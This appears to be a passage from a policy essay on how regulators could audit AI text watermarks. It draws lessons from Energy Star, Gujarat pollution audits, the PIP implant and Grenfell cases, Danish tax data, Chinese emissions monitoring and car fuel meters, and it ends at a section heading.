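Self-certification is cheap and fast, because a developer has to test its mark anyway and knows it better than anybody else. A third-party certifier charges a fee and takes longer, but it sees many firms' products and learns what a good product looks like. A regulator that certifies products itself doesn't depend on any firm's business, but it has to recruit experts on public salaries, and every new product adds to its backlog.

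| | Cost | Speed | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Lowest | Minutes to days | Knows its own product best | None |
| Third-party certification | A fee for each product or each year | Days to months | Grows with each client | Depends on who hires and pays the certifier |
| Certification by the regulator | Public money or a levy | Slow if staff are few | Hard to recruit and keep | Needs no firm's custom, but may defend its own past approvals |

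Fast certification matters more for AI models than for refrigerators, since a developer may replace a model several times a year. If certification takes three months, the developer could replace the model soon after it is certified.

### Energy Star and the gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is an American label for products that use little energy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992 and shared the work with the Department of Energy from 1996. For most kinds of product, a manufacturer signed a partnership agreement, filled in a form with its own energy figures and received the label. EPA tested no labelled products before 2002 and only 244 models from 2002 to 2009. By 2009, more than 40,000 models carried the label.

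The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this process with fake applications. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how its staff invented four manufacturers, gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the label on 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star accepted all four firms as partners within two weeks. It approved 15 of the products, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

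Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, a refrigerator within a day, and a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials told the investigators that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because an automated system handled the form and the energy figures looked plausible. One company's website illustrated its "room air cleaner" with a picture of a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. A dehumidifier listed as 20% more efficient than any on the official list prompted an email asking whether the figure was right, and it was approved after the investigators said yes.

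Only four of the 20 products needed a check by an outside body. Energy Star rejected a light bulb and a ventilating fan because officials checked the claims with the designated laboratory or trade registry. For the air cleaner, the form had a space for a file number from a safety laboratory, which the investigators left blank. They later said by email that the product met the standard, and nobody asked the laboratory. The fourth product, a string of lights with invented results from an invented laboratory, was among the three that never got an answer. So a requirement for outside testing stopped a fake only where an official contacted the tester. A regulator of AI marks should therefore receive results from the laboratory rather than through the developer.

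GAO's test measured how easily a fake product could get the label, not how many real products with the label used more energy than they should. EPA replied that 98% of the products it tested in a 2009 review had passed, according to Builder's *Government Fortifies Energy Star Product Testing*.

The two agencies had already agreed in September 2009 to tighten the programme. From 1 January 2011, a manufacturer needed a certificate from a body that EPA recognised, with test results from a recognised laboratory. Certifiers also had to test some of the labelled products every year. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) explains that certifiers take these products from shops and warehouses where possible and may not let the manufacturer choose the sample. According to ENERGY STAR, they test between 5% and 20% of models each year, depending on the type of product, and the brand owner pays. Under the rules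 in ENERGY STAR (2026), EPA may nominate up to half of the models to be tested, and the certifier picks the rest at random.

According to ENERGY STAR (2024), certifiers finished testing 1,218 models in 2023 and the programme disqualified 74 of them, a compliance rate of 94%. The rate was 98% in 2009, but the drop doesn't show that products got worse, because part of the sample is models that somebody already had a reason to suspect. If half the sample were suspected models that failed 10% of the time, and the other half were randomly chosen models that failed 2% of the time, the overall failure rate would be 6%, although only about 2% of labelled products were bad. A regulator that publishes failure rates for marks should report the random part of the sample separately so that readers can follow the trend.

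Light bulbs provide better evidence that testing changed anything. They failed more often than other products, and many brands buy them from the same few factories. From 2013, when a brand's compact fluorescent bulb failed, EPA required extra tests of other models from the same factory. ENERGY STAR reports that the disqualification rate then fell meaningfully, though there was no comparison group, so other causes are possible. The ENERGY STAR programme closed its bulb category in 2024, and its leadership has since passed from EPA to the Department of Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The same rule would work well for AI marks. If a watermark that one small company licenses from a vendor fails, the regulator should test every other product that uses that vendor's watermark.

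The reform left one weakness in place. The manufacturer still chooses its certifier, from more than twenty, and pays it. In 2011 the Department of Energy was also planning to test some products at its own expense. Officials thought the overlap in testing might show whether laboratories applied the procedures in the same way.

### What auditors in Gujarat reported

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly auditing can fail when a firm hires its own auditor and nobody checks the result. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, subject to safeguards that were strict on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly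 $480) for an audit, but measuring the pollution properly cost a typical textile plant's auditor about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors had presumably skipped the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system for two years. They took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to a scheme with these features:

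- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

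At the end of the second year the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants outside the scheme, without telling the auditors beforehand. This allowed a direct comparison between what auditors reported and what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys:

| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | about 85% | 56% |
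| Plants in the new scheme | about 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new scheme cut such false reports by about 80%. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the repeat measurements found that only 41% were. The invented readings clustered just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good. Auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat measurements put only 19% there. If several developers reported detection rates just above a required 95%, a regulator should ask why.

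About six months after the last audits, plants in the scheme also had average pollution readings 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The gap in average readings also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants outside the scheme, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

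The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. Honest reports made the worst plants clean up because those plants were likely to be penalized. If the AI Office received accurate detection rates but never acted on mediocre ones, developers would have little reason to improve a mediocre mark.

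Duflo and her colleagues tested the features as one package, because 473 plants were too few to try each separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements. The features probably depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business.

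The improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms, because some audit firms worked for plants inside and outside the scheme at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants inside. There is also some evidence on pay for accuracy, which started a year after the rest of the scheme. Reported pollution at plants in the scheme had been drifting down, and it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. But the bonus started at every plant in the scheme at once, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump.

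Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They also warn that two years is a short time and that auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people who check them.

India has since adopted part of the design nationally. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require auditors to be assigned to projects by a random method. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that a project's owner commissions, so it isn't clear which audits the random method covers. If a government official's report conflicts with the auditor's, the official's prevails. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by law students published by Law and Other Things, objects to this and to the lack of any duty to publish the audit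 reports. The objection about publication seems stronger, because an official who can overrule a bad auditor is useful, provided that outsiders can see both reports.

### Certifiers that missed the danger

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. It closed in 2010, after investigators found that it had been filling them with cheap industrial silicone. EU law required an outside certificate for such implants, and PIP had one from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

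French courts took more than a decade to decide whether that was good enough. A court found TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. In 2018 France's highest court overturned the 2015 ruling, holding that TÜV's obligations did include checking the implants, as Reuters reported. By then another court had ordered TÜV to pay €60 million towards possible compensation for 20,000 women, according to Medical Xpress (2018), and TÜV still maintained that the fraud had been undetectable.

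An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence disagreed in February 2021, in a case involving more than 13,000 women. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) quotes its finding that TÜV should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. Other appeal courts reached very different conclusions that year, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). In 2024 the highest court held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections that the circumstances called for (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

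The dispute lasted so long partly because the law did not spell out what a certifier must do. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a German case about the same implants, that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted that year, now requires at least one unannounced audit every five years. A law on AI marks should list the auditor's duties from the start.

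In June 2017 a fire spread up the new cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in September 2024, criticised manufacturers for misleading the market and also criticised the bodies that tested and certified their products. One insulation maker, Celotex, had passed a large fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards placed at critical points on the test wall. The laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, did not mention the boards in its report, so a reader would have thought the insulation had passed without them.

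The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the British Board of Agrément, which certified the cladding panels, had not managed the conflict between keeping its customers and examining their products rigorously. Arconic, which made the panels, had withheld damaging test results from the Board. An AI developer could do the equivalent of what Celotex did with its boards by raising the watermark's strength for the test, and the auditor could leave that setting out of its report. An audit report should therefore state every setting in force during the test, and the auditor should check that the public service uses the same ones.

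The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator assess products and issue the certificates. The British government accepted the idea of a single regulator but refused to give it that task, arguing that a regulator which tests and certifies products would itself have a conflict of interest. The same reasoning applies to the AI Office. If it certified a watermark that later proved weak, it would have to choose between punishing the developer and protecting its own reputation. The Office would do better to choose the auditors, receive their reports and decide how to act on them.

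### Who could audit a mark, and what they need to see

Measuring detection rates requires people who can generate text through an ordinary account, collect comparable human writing in many languages and do the statistics. A university group or a national measurement institute could do this, since Puccetti's comparison of six watermarks used free software. Examining the marking software requires security engineers, like those who test the chips in bank cards. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing secure products, private laboratories do the testing and a government agency, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, issues the certificate.

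The people who know most about watermarks mostly work for developers or sell watermarks. India's rules bar an auditor from auditing work that its own firm has done, and a similar rule should bar a vendor from certifying a watermark it sells. The AI Office could also test candidate certifiers by sending each one the same passages, marked with an open-source watermark at strengths that only the Office knows, and accepting those that measure the strengths correctly.

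How much access an auditor needs depends on the question:

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the detector recognise ordinary output? | An ordinary account and the detector |
| Is the mark faint, or is the threshold strict? | A detector that returns a score |
| Has the developer turned the mark down, or does the text leave little room for it? | The key and the model's word probabilities |
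| Who changed the settings, and why? | The change history and the unpublished test results |
| Does all the output that needs a mark get one? | Usage totals and the marking software's logs |

The check in the last row is the equivalent of PIP's gel invoices. A developer that bills by the token knows how many tokens its models produced in a month, and its marking software can count how many it marked. Suppose a developer produced 10 trillion tokens and marked 6 trillion. If source code and other exempt output account for 3 trillion, another trillion should have been marked and wasn't. This check takes little work and doesn't depend on the detector. It would miss text marked at a very low strength, so it can't replace the other tests.

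An auditor who reads only the high-level description that the Code requires would be inspecting the process but not the product, which is how TÜV described its own role.

### Keeping the key secret

Auditors can use a key without seeing it. The developer can keep the key inside a sealed device or a locked-down server that also runs the auditor's counting software. The auditor feeds in passages and the model's word probabilities and gets back only the totals. The developer could cheat by loading a key that it uses only for audits, so the auditor should first generate text through an ordinary account and confirm that the device detects the mark in it.

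This matters more if auditors rotate. If each new auditor received a copy of the key, the number of people holding it would grow every few years, and any of them could leak it. Replacing the key after every audit would not help much, because the detector would have more old keys to check each time.

Confidentiality should cover the key, the code and the users' text, but the auditor's report should be public, including the detection rates, the false positive rates and the test conditions.

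### Paying, rotating and disciplining auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large online platforms. Each platform chooses and pays its auditor, but may not use the same one for more than ten years in a row. This structure resembles Gujarat's old system, where a three-year limit did not prevent false reports because the plant also chose the next auditor. Platforms must publish their audit reports, which gives outsiders a chance to spot a weak audit. But outsiders would find it hard to criticise a weak audit of a watermark without access to the detector.

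For marks, the AI Office could draw an auditor at random from its accepted list, excluding any that do other business with the developer. Drawing a new one every year would be wasteful, because auditors need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex cases like this, and two or three years seems reasonable. The developer should not be able to dismiss the auditor or negotiate the fee.

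Repeat measurements should be easier to interpret for marks than for factories, where pollution changes from day to day. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 marked passages and reports a detection rate of 95%. If that is the true rate, a second team testing 1,000 fresh passages of the same kind will usually get a result within two percentage points of the auditor's. If the second team gets 90%, somebody has almost certainly made a mistake, reported falsely or changed the system between the tests. The second team should repeat about a fifth of each auditor's tests, as in Gujarat, without saying which ones.

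Gujarat's bonus for accuracy is worth copying, but the formula should add up the sizes of an auditor's errors, regardless of direction. The Gujarat formula averaged the differences between auditors' readings and repeat readings across pollutants, so overstating one could cancel out understating another. Using the same formula for marks would let an auditor overstate the rate for Estonian and understate the rate for English without losing any pay.

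The threat of losing accreditation can do much to deter lenient audits, provided that somebody checks the auditors' work. Suppose an auditor has 15 clients, each of whom pays €150,000 a year and may choose its own auditor. A harsh report might lose the auditor one client, or €150,000 a year, while losing its accreditation would cost it €2.25 million a year. A one-in-15 chance of losing accreditation is therefore enough to offset the gain from leniency. Gujarat's regulator could revoke auditors' accreditation, but nobody repeated their measurements, so they ran almost no risk of losing it. Assigning auditors at random also removes most of the gain from leniency, since a lenient auditor can't win the client's business for next year, though the developer could still offer a bribe.

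Lawsuits would probably add less than they did in the PIP case. Women with PIP implants could show that the product was in their bodies, and a court could award each of them a fixed sum. A reader deceived by an unmarked article would find it very hard to prove that a careless auditor caused the loss. A company that had built its product on a certified watermark and had to replace the watermark would have a clearer claim.

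Unlimited liability could also drive good auditors away or make them charge more to cover insurance, because few would risk a claim of €60 million for a fee of €150,000. The law could cap ordinary claims at a multiple of the fee and remove the cap for deliberate falsehoods. German law limits the liability of company auditors in a broadly similar way. The regulator should also be able to fine an auditor directly, reclaim its fee and make it pay for a new audit.

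### Too few auditors, and firms too small to pay

Hardly anyone has ever audited a commercial watermark, which is a fair objection to mandatory audits. Energy Star had recognised more than 350 testing and certification organisations by August 2011, but many of them already tested appliances and followed established international standards. No such industry exists for marks. The Gujarat experiment is somewhat encouraging because more auditors volunteered than the scheme needed once the fee covered the cost of the work. The requirement could also start with the handful of companies whose models generate most AI text. A dozen competent teams would probably be enough for them, and scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre could do the repeat measurements.

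With so few auditors, requiring a certificate before every release would cause long delays. The developer could instead test each new model itself, send the results to the AI Office and release the model, and the assigned auditor would repeat the tests within, say, 60 days. This would be a poor rule for medical implants, because a surgeon has to remove them if the certifier was wrong. A weak watermark does less damage in two months, although text published during that time will always carry it. A developer whose results turned out to be wrong could lose the right to release models before the auditor has tested them.

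Small firms need a cheaper audit more than an exemption. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that marks are most often missing in apps built on another company's model, so exempting small app makers would leave the worst gaps unchecked. Most of these firms don't need a full examination. If an auditor has already tested the watermark at the company that built it, the small firm only has to show that the mark is switched on and still readable in the files users download. An auditor could check that in a day with a few hundred samples.

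A common fund can also spread the cost. Suppose that each year ten large developers need audits costing €150,000 each, 200 small firms need checks costing €10,000 each, and the repeat measurements cost €500,000. The total is €4 million. If the firms had a combined turnover of €40 billion, a levy of 0.01% of turnover would cover this. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would contribute €1 million, and one with a turnover of €5 million would contribute €500. The large companies would be subsidising the small ones and would probably object, but the EU already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their own supervision. The €1 million contribution is also one-fiftieth of what the company in the earlier example stood to gain by weakening its mark.

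## Giving outsiders their own means of measurement

Even an auditor assigned and paid by the authority works mostly from material the developer supplies, such as its detector, its logs and its settings on the day of the audit. The developer has less scope to make this material look better if someone else already holds data on the same question. Income tax is good evidence of this, because employers or banks also report some kinds of income to the tax office, while only the taxpayer reports others.

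### Two kinds of income in Denmark

Danish employers report wages and banks report interest directly to the tax office. People declare other income, such as earnings from self-employment, themselves. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who had filed tax returns. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year the tax office sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit.

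The audits found that people had hidden about 0.3% of the income that someone else also reported, and roughly 40% of the income that only they could report. Because about 95% of income was also reported by someone else, total evasion was just over 2%. After an audit, people declared more of their self-reported income the following year. The letters had a similar effect, and warning people that an audit was certain worked better than warning them that one was possible. Audits and letters had little effect on the income that employers and banks reported, since little of it was hidden.

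The comparison was not randomized, and a plumber who takes cash differs from a nurse on a salary in more than how their income is reported. The audits also missed untraceable cash, so people probably hide more than 40% of self-reported income. But honesty alone doesn't explain why a population hides 40% of one kind of income and almost none of another.

An outside source of data on AI marks has to belong to somebody who doesn't profit from a weak mark. Tax reporting depends on a similar condition. A nurse who understates her salary is almost certain to be caught, even without an audit, because the tax office already has the figure from her employer. The employer has no reason to help her lie, since it deducts her wage from its own taxable profit. This protection fails if the other party gains from the lie, as when a customer pays a builder in cash for a discount.

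A second source of measurements mainly raises the chance of a fine. If an outside body measured the mark every month, the chance that somebody tests it would rise from the 50% in the earlier example to nearly 100%, and repeated measurement might raise the chance of revealing a shortfall from 60% to 90%. The chance of a fine would then rise from 15% to 45%. The fine needed to cancel a gain of €50 million would fall from €333 million, which is more than the company can legally be fined, to €111 million.

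### Smokestack monitors and satellites in China

From July 2014, China's existing coal power plants had to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide. In most regions the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre. In "key regions", the heavily polluted and populous areas around cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, it fell to 50. Monitors in the plants' own smokestacks measured the gas every hour and uploaded the readings to a public website.

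Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked these readings against a NASA satellite that measures sulphur dioxide. The satellite can't separate neighbouring chimneys, so they averaged its readings over a circle of 35 kilometres around each plant and kept only the 35 plants that each made up at least half of the generating capacity in their circle.

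| | Plants' own monitors | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with the limit of 200 | down 32.5% | down 20.8% |
| Key regions with the limit of 50 | down 51% | no change |

These are changes in logarithms, so the 51% corresponds to an ordinary percentage fall of about 40%. In the regions with the easier limit, the plants' reports and the satellite data broadly matched in showing cleaner air. In the key regions, the plants reported the largest improvement, but the satellite detected none.

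Karplus and colleagues consider falsified or selectively omitted readings a plausible explanation. Plants might instead have shifted production to boilers without monitors, which would have misled the public just as much without altering any readings. The researchers found no sign that other factories nearby had started to pollute more. The key-region result rests on only 190 monthly observations, or about seven plants, and the satellite estimate is too imprecise to exclude a fall of up to 19%, though that would still be far less than the plants reported.

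Not all plants misreported. The share of hours in which key-region plants reported meeting the limit dropped from 100% to around 50% after the deadline, so many admitted breaking it. The gap between the sources appeared where the rule had become expensive to obey. At the time, the penalty for falsifying data was also lower than the penalty for breaking the limit. Similarly, a developer's own detection rates may be accurate today, while the Code sets no minimum rate, but become less accurate once a law requires 95%.

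The satellite was useful even though it was much cruder than the smokestack monitors. An outside measurement of marks can also be rough and still useful, as long as the developer can't influence it and someone repeats it before and after a rule changes.

### Cars that record their own fuel use

A product can also carry a meter that records how it performs in ordinary use. Since 2021, new combustion and hybrid cars in the EU have needed a device that records their lifetime fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car is serviced. Since May 2023, national inspectors have also collected them at roadworthiness tests, if the owner agrees.

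The data were poor at first. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) had usable readings for only 7.2% of the cars registered in 2021. Jaguar Land Rover supplied them for 43% of its cars, but most manufacturers did so for less than 5%. A few manufacturers with wireless transmission dominated the sample, so its petrol and diesel cars were heavier than the average new car. Manufacturers must now explain why they leave cars out.

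Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, used readings from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. Petrol and diesel cars emitted 18% more carbon dioxide than their official figure in 2021 and 19% more in 2023. Plug-in hybrids emitted 265% more than their official figure in 2021 and 401% more, or about five times the figure, in 2023. The official test assumes that owners drive much of the distance on battery power, but they actually drive far less of it that way. No laboratory could have found this error, because it was in an assumption about how people use the car.

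The response to the meter readings is still unsettled. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (Popa, 2026) reports that newer data from 220,000 cars put plug-in hybrids at 145 grams per kilometre, compared with an official 24, and that the industry wants the EU to cancel a correction planned for 2027. According to the EEA, the EU's environment agency, the Commission has until 31 December 2026 to publish a method for using the readings to adjust manufacturers' official figures from 2030.

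Manufacturers also build the on-board meters that record their vehicles' fuel use. When the ICCT tested trucks, the on-board figure was about 3.5% lower than the reading from a separate fuel flow meter. ICCT's *Avoiding a gap between certified and real-world CO2 emissions* adds that only manufacturers can see how the engine computer processes the signal, so nobody else can tell whether it could be more accurate. Díaz and colleagues compared the car data with a German website where drivers log their own fuel purchases. The logs showed a smaller gap between certified and real-world figures for petrol and diesel cars, 11–12%. Both sources show the gap growing, but neither covers a random sample of drivers, so its exact size is uncertain.

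A similar meter for AI marks would be easy to build. The marking software could run the detector on one answer in every 10,000 as soon as the model finishes it, store the score, date, product and language, and delete the text. The developer would send the authority a monthly table of average scores, which would reveal any product with the mark switched off and any language in which the mark is faint. Since the developer would build this meter too, the authority should compare the table with samples from ordinary accounts. In the earlier example with a secret half of the vocabulary, 400-word passages marked at full strength average a score of four. If the developer's table shows four and outsiders keep measuring three, the developer should have to explain the difference.

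### Counting missing data against the company

The Chinese plants' records also had gaps, averaging 19 days, during which firms reported that their pollution controls were not working properly. In the key regions, plants reported much better compliance after a gap than before it, while elsewhere reported compliance changed little. A company that may leave out periods when its controls are failing can look compliant without falsifying data.

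The US Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, has a rule for this. Power plants must hold an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit, and monitors measure the gas continuously. When a monitor fails, the plant has to fill in each missing hour with a substitute value, which gets worse as the gap lengthens and as the monitor's record deteriorates:

| Share of the past year's operating hours with valid data | Substitute for a short gap | Substitute for a longer gap |
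|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (up to 24 hours) | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (up to 8 hours) | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Under 80% | The highest concentration the plant could produce | The same |

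Every extra ton reported uses up an allowance, so a broken monitor costs the plant money and gives it good reason to make repairs quickly. The rule works without proof of why the monitor failed. A plant could still gain by switching the monitor off just as emissions are about to jump above the substitute value, for instance when a scrubber (the equipment that removes sulphur from the exhaust) breaks down. Plants with scrubbers must therefore use the maximum unless their records show that the scrubber was working during the gap.

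The equivalent rule for marks is that an unavailable detector or a lost record counts as a failed test. Suppose the authority submits 1,000 marked passages, and the detector recognises 912, misses 28 and times out on the other 60. If the requirement is 95%, the developer passes with a detection rate of 97% when the timeouts are ignored, but fails with 91.2% when they count as misses. Without this rule, a developer that saw a test going badly could take the detector offline to avoid failing.

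The rule should treat short faults mildly, as the American one does. The authority could resubmit an unanswered passage the next day, and only a second failure would count. The authority should also have its own connection to the detector, because a flood of requests from strangers could otherwise make an honest developer fail. If a developer can't produce its settings history for a given month, the authority would treat that month's output as unmarked. A model may have a good reason to refuse a test prompt, so the tester should replace that prompt with another from the same category and publish the number of refusals.

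### Who could hold a detector

The authority could hold its own copy of each detector. The European Commission's Code already requires a signatory that built its own detector to make it available to the market surveillance authorities if the signatory stops offering it without a replacement, for example because the business closes. A law could extend this to every version of the detector while the company is still trading. The authority could then test passages without revealing which ones, and it could run last year's detector on this year's text. An undisclosed change to the threshold would show up when the public detector and the deposited copy disagreed. If the deposited copy stopped recognising fresh text from ordinary accounts, the developer would have changed its mark without depositing the new version.

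For a watermark like Claude's, however, anyone with the detector software can also extract the key unless a sealed device protects it. An office that stored the keys of dozens of companies would be a more attractive target for thieves than any single company. If a key leaked, the developer could switch to a new one for new output, but nobody could trust a positive result under the old key, so everything published with it would in effect lose its mark. Governments might also misuse the keys. An official embarrassed by a leaked memo could have it reworded slightly until it carried an AI company's mark, then dismiss it as machine-written. Splitting each key between the authority, the developer and a university, so that any two must cooperate to use it, would make both theft and misuse harder.

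Several developers could form a consortium and run one detector together. The Code requires signatories to make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027, and permits them to do so through a shared detector that any signatory may join. A teacher or a journalist could then check a text without guessing which company's model wrote it. However, the members would be the companies whose marks need checking, and they share an interest in lenient tests. A joint detector also produces more false positives with each company's watermark it checks. With 20 companies' watermarks, keeping the total false-positive rate at 1% means allowing each company only about 0.05%. At that threshold, a detector catches a full-strength mark in only about 77% of 400-word articles, down from 95%. The consortium should publish results separately for each member, since a combined figure could hide the worst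 one.

*A mark that anyone can read.* The Code also permits a "publicly readable signpost", a simple mark in the content that indicates which company's detector to use. Anybody could count signposts without permission, so they are a good way to measure coverage. They wouldn't measure the strength of the secret watermark, and a developer could keep a perfect signpost alongside a very faint watermark. Anyone who can read a signpost can also remove it or copy it onto a human's work. That matters less than the same attack on the watermark, because the detector can still check the content properly, and the Code doesn't allow a signpost to weaken the other marks.

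A developer could go further and let anyone read the watermark itself with a public key, as signed metadata does. Researchers have designed text watermarks that hide a digital signature in the words, which nobody can forge without the private key. But the signature can be verified only if it is almost intact, and light editing usually destroys it. For text that people are likely to edit, a public watermark is therefore more useful alongside a secret one than as a replacement for it.

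### Committing to settings in advance

A developer can also commit to its settings without publishing them. Before each quarter, it would create a file listing the key, the strength setting, the cut-off for predictable text, the detector's threshold and the products covered, and publish the file's cryptographic hash. The hash is a short string computed from the file. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. An auditor who later sees the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the listed settings haven't changed since the start of the quarter.

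The file also needs a long random string. Without one, a rival who already knew the key could try a few thousand combinations of strength and threshold until the hash matched. The developer must also publish exactly one hash for each model and period on a list that it can't edit. Otherwise it could publish hashes of five different files and later reveal whichever file suited it.

A hash proves only that the file has not changed. The service may have run on other settings, so the auditor has to take text that outsiders collected during the quarter and check that its scores match what the committed settings should produce. A developer can also commit to weak settings, and the hash would then help prove which settings it chose, but the mark would still be poor.

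Signed version logs extend the same idea to changes within the quarter. Each time somebody changes a setting, the software adds an entry with the time, the person and the hash of the previous entry, and signs it. Altering or deleting an old entry would invalidate every later one, and outsiders who keep a copy of the latest hash would notice. Companies that issue website certificates already record them in similar public logs, and Chrome rejects certificates that are missing from them. For marks, the log could stay confidential while the hashes are public. But a developer may bypass the log, or hide one important change among thousands of routine experiments.

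Under the Code, anyone who checks content can ask for the result as a digitally signed file containing a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. A newspaper that saves a signed positive result in March and receives a negative one for the same article in December can prove that the detector changed. The developer can't erase this evidence, because it is on the newspaper's computer. The signed file should also include the detector's version number, which the Code doesn't require.

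Outsiders need to keep these files because the developer mostly can't. For privacy reasons, the Code requires signatories to delete uploaded content immediately after checking it, so an auditor who asks a year later what people submitted will find very little.

### Cryptographic proofs and protected chips

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer could publish the hash of its key and threshold, then attach a proof to each detector result showing that the detector used them. This is practical or close to it, because the calculation is small and mostly involves hashing words and counting. Users would no longer have to trust the company to run the detector honestly.

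Proving that the model marked its output properly is much harder. The developer would have to prove how each word was chosen from probabilities computed by a model with perhaps hundreds of billions of parameters, and generating such a proof takes many times as much computation as running the model. The developer could prove the final step alone, in which the key and a list of probabilities determine the word, but the auditor would then have to trust that the list came from the model.

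Protected chips are a cheaper compromise. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and produce a signed statement identifying that program. If the marking step ran there, an outsider could confirm that the approved version had handled a given answer. But the outsider would have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have extracted secrets from several generations of these chips. Some of the attacks require physical access to the machine, which is a serious drawback here because the developer, or a cloud company it pays, usually has that access.

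Proofs and chips cannot establish that every answer went through the approved program. A developer could route its cheapest product around that program, though an audit that compared generated tokens with marked tokens would reveal this. These techniques therefore suit companies whose marks have already passed ordinary tests, where they can reduce how much an auditor needs to see. If a regulator made them compulsory now, it would spend its effort on the hardest part of the problem while some companies still have no public detector.

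### Samples from platforms and researchers

Social networks, publishers and universities handle AI content after people have cropped, translated and rewritten it, so their samples reflect real use better than content generated for a test. The Code encourages signatories to build detection into platforms, and a platform with detection could count how often each company's mark appears.

A platform can count how often a developer's mark appears in new posts, and the developer can't prevent it. Suppose a platform finds one developer's mark in 4% of new posts in May and 1.5% in June, while the developer reports steady usage. The developer may have changed its mark, its customers may have moved to another platform, or the platform may have started compressing pictures more heavily. The count isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the authority can use it to ask what changed in June.

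In a sample of posts collected online, nobody knows which unmarked posts an AI wrote. A low count of marked posts could mean that the marks are weak or that AI wrote fewer posts, so measuring a detection rate requires some content of known origin. Researchers could recruit a few thousand volunteers across the EU's languages who agree to share the AI's answers from their ordinary accounts, with private details removed. The volunteers would not be typical of all users, but the developer could not easily identify them, and researchers could track the same accounts from month to month.

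Some platforms also belong to developers. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI is part of the same company as X. A platform's figures for its parent's mark deserve the same suspicion as any self-reported figures, though it has an incentive to report faults in a rival's mark. The Code requires signatories to follow up substantiated shortcomings that third parties report, which at least gives researchers a formal way to report their findings.

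### Why access helps forgers, and what tiers can do

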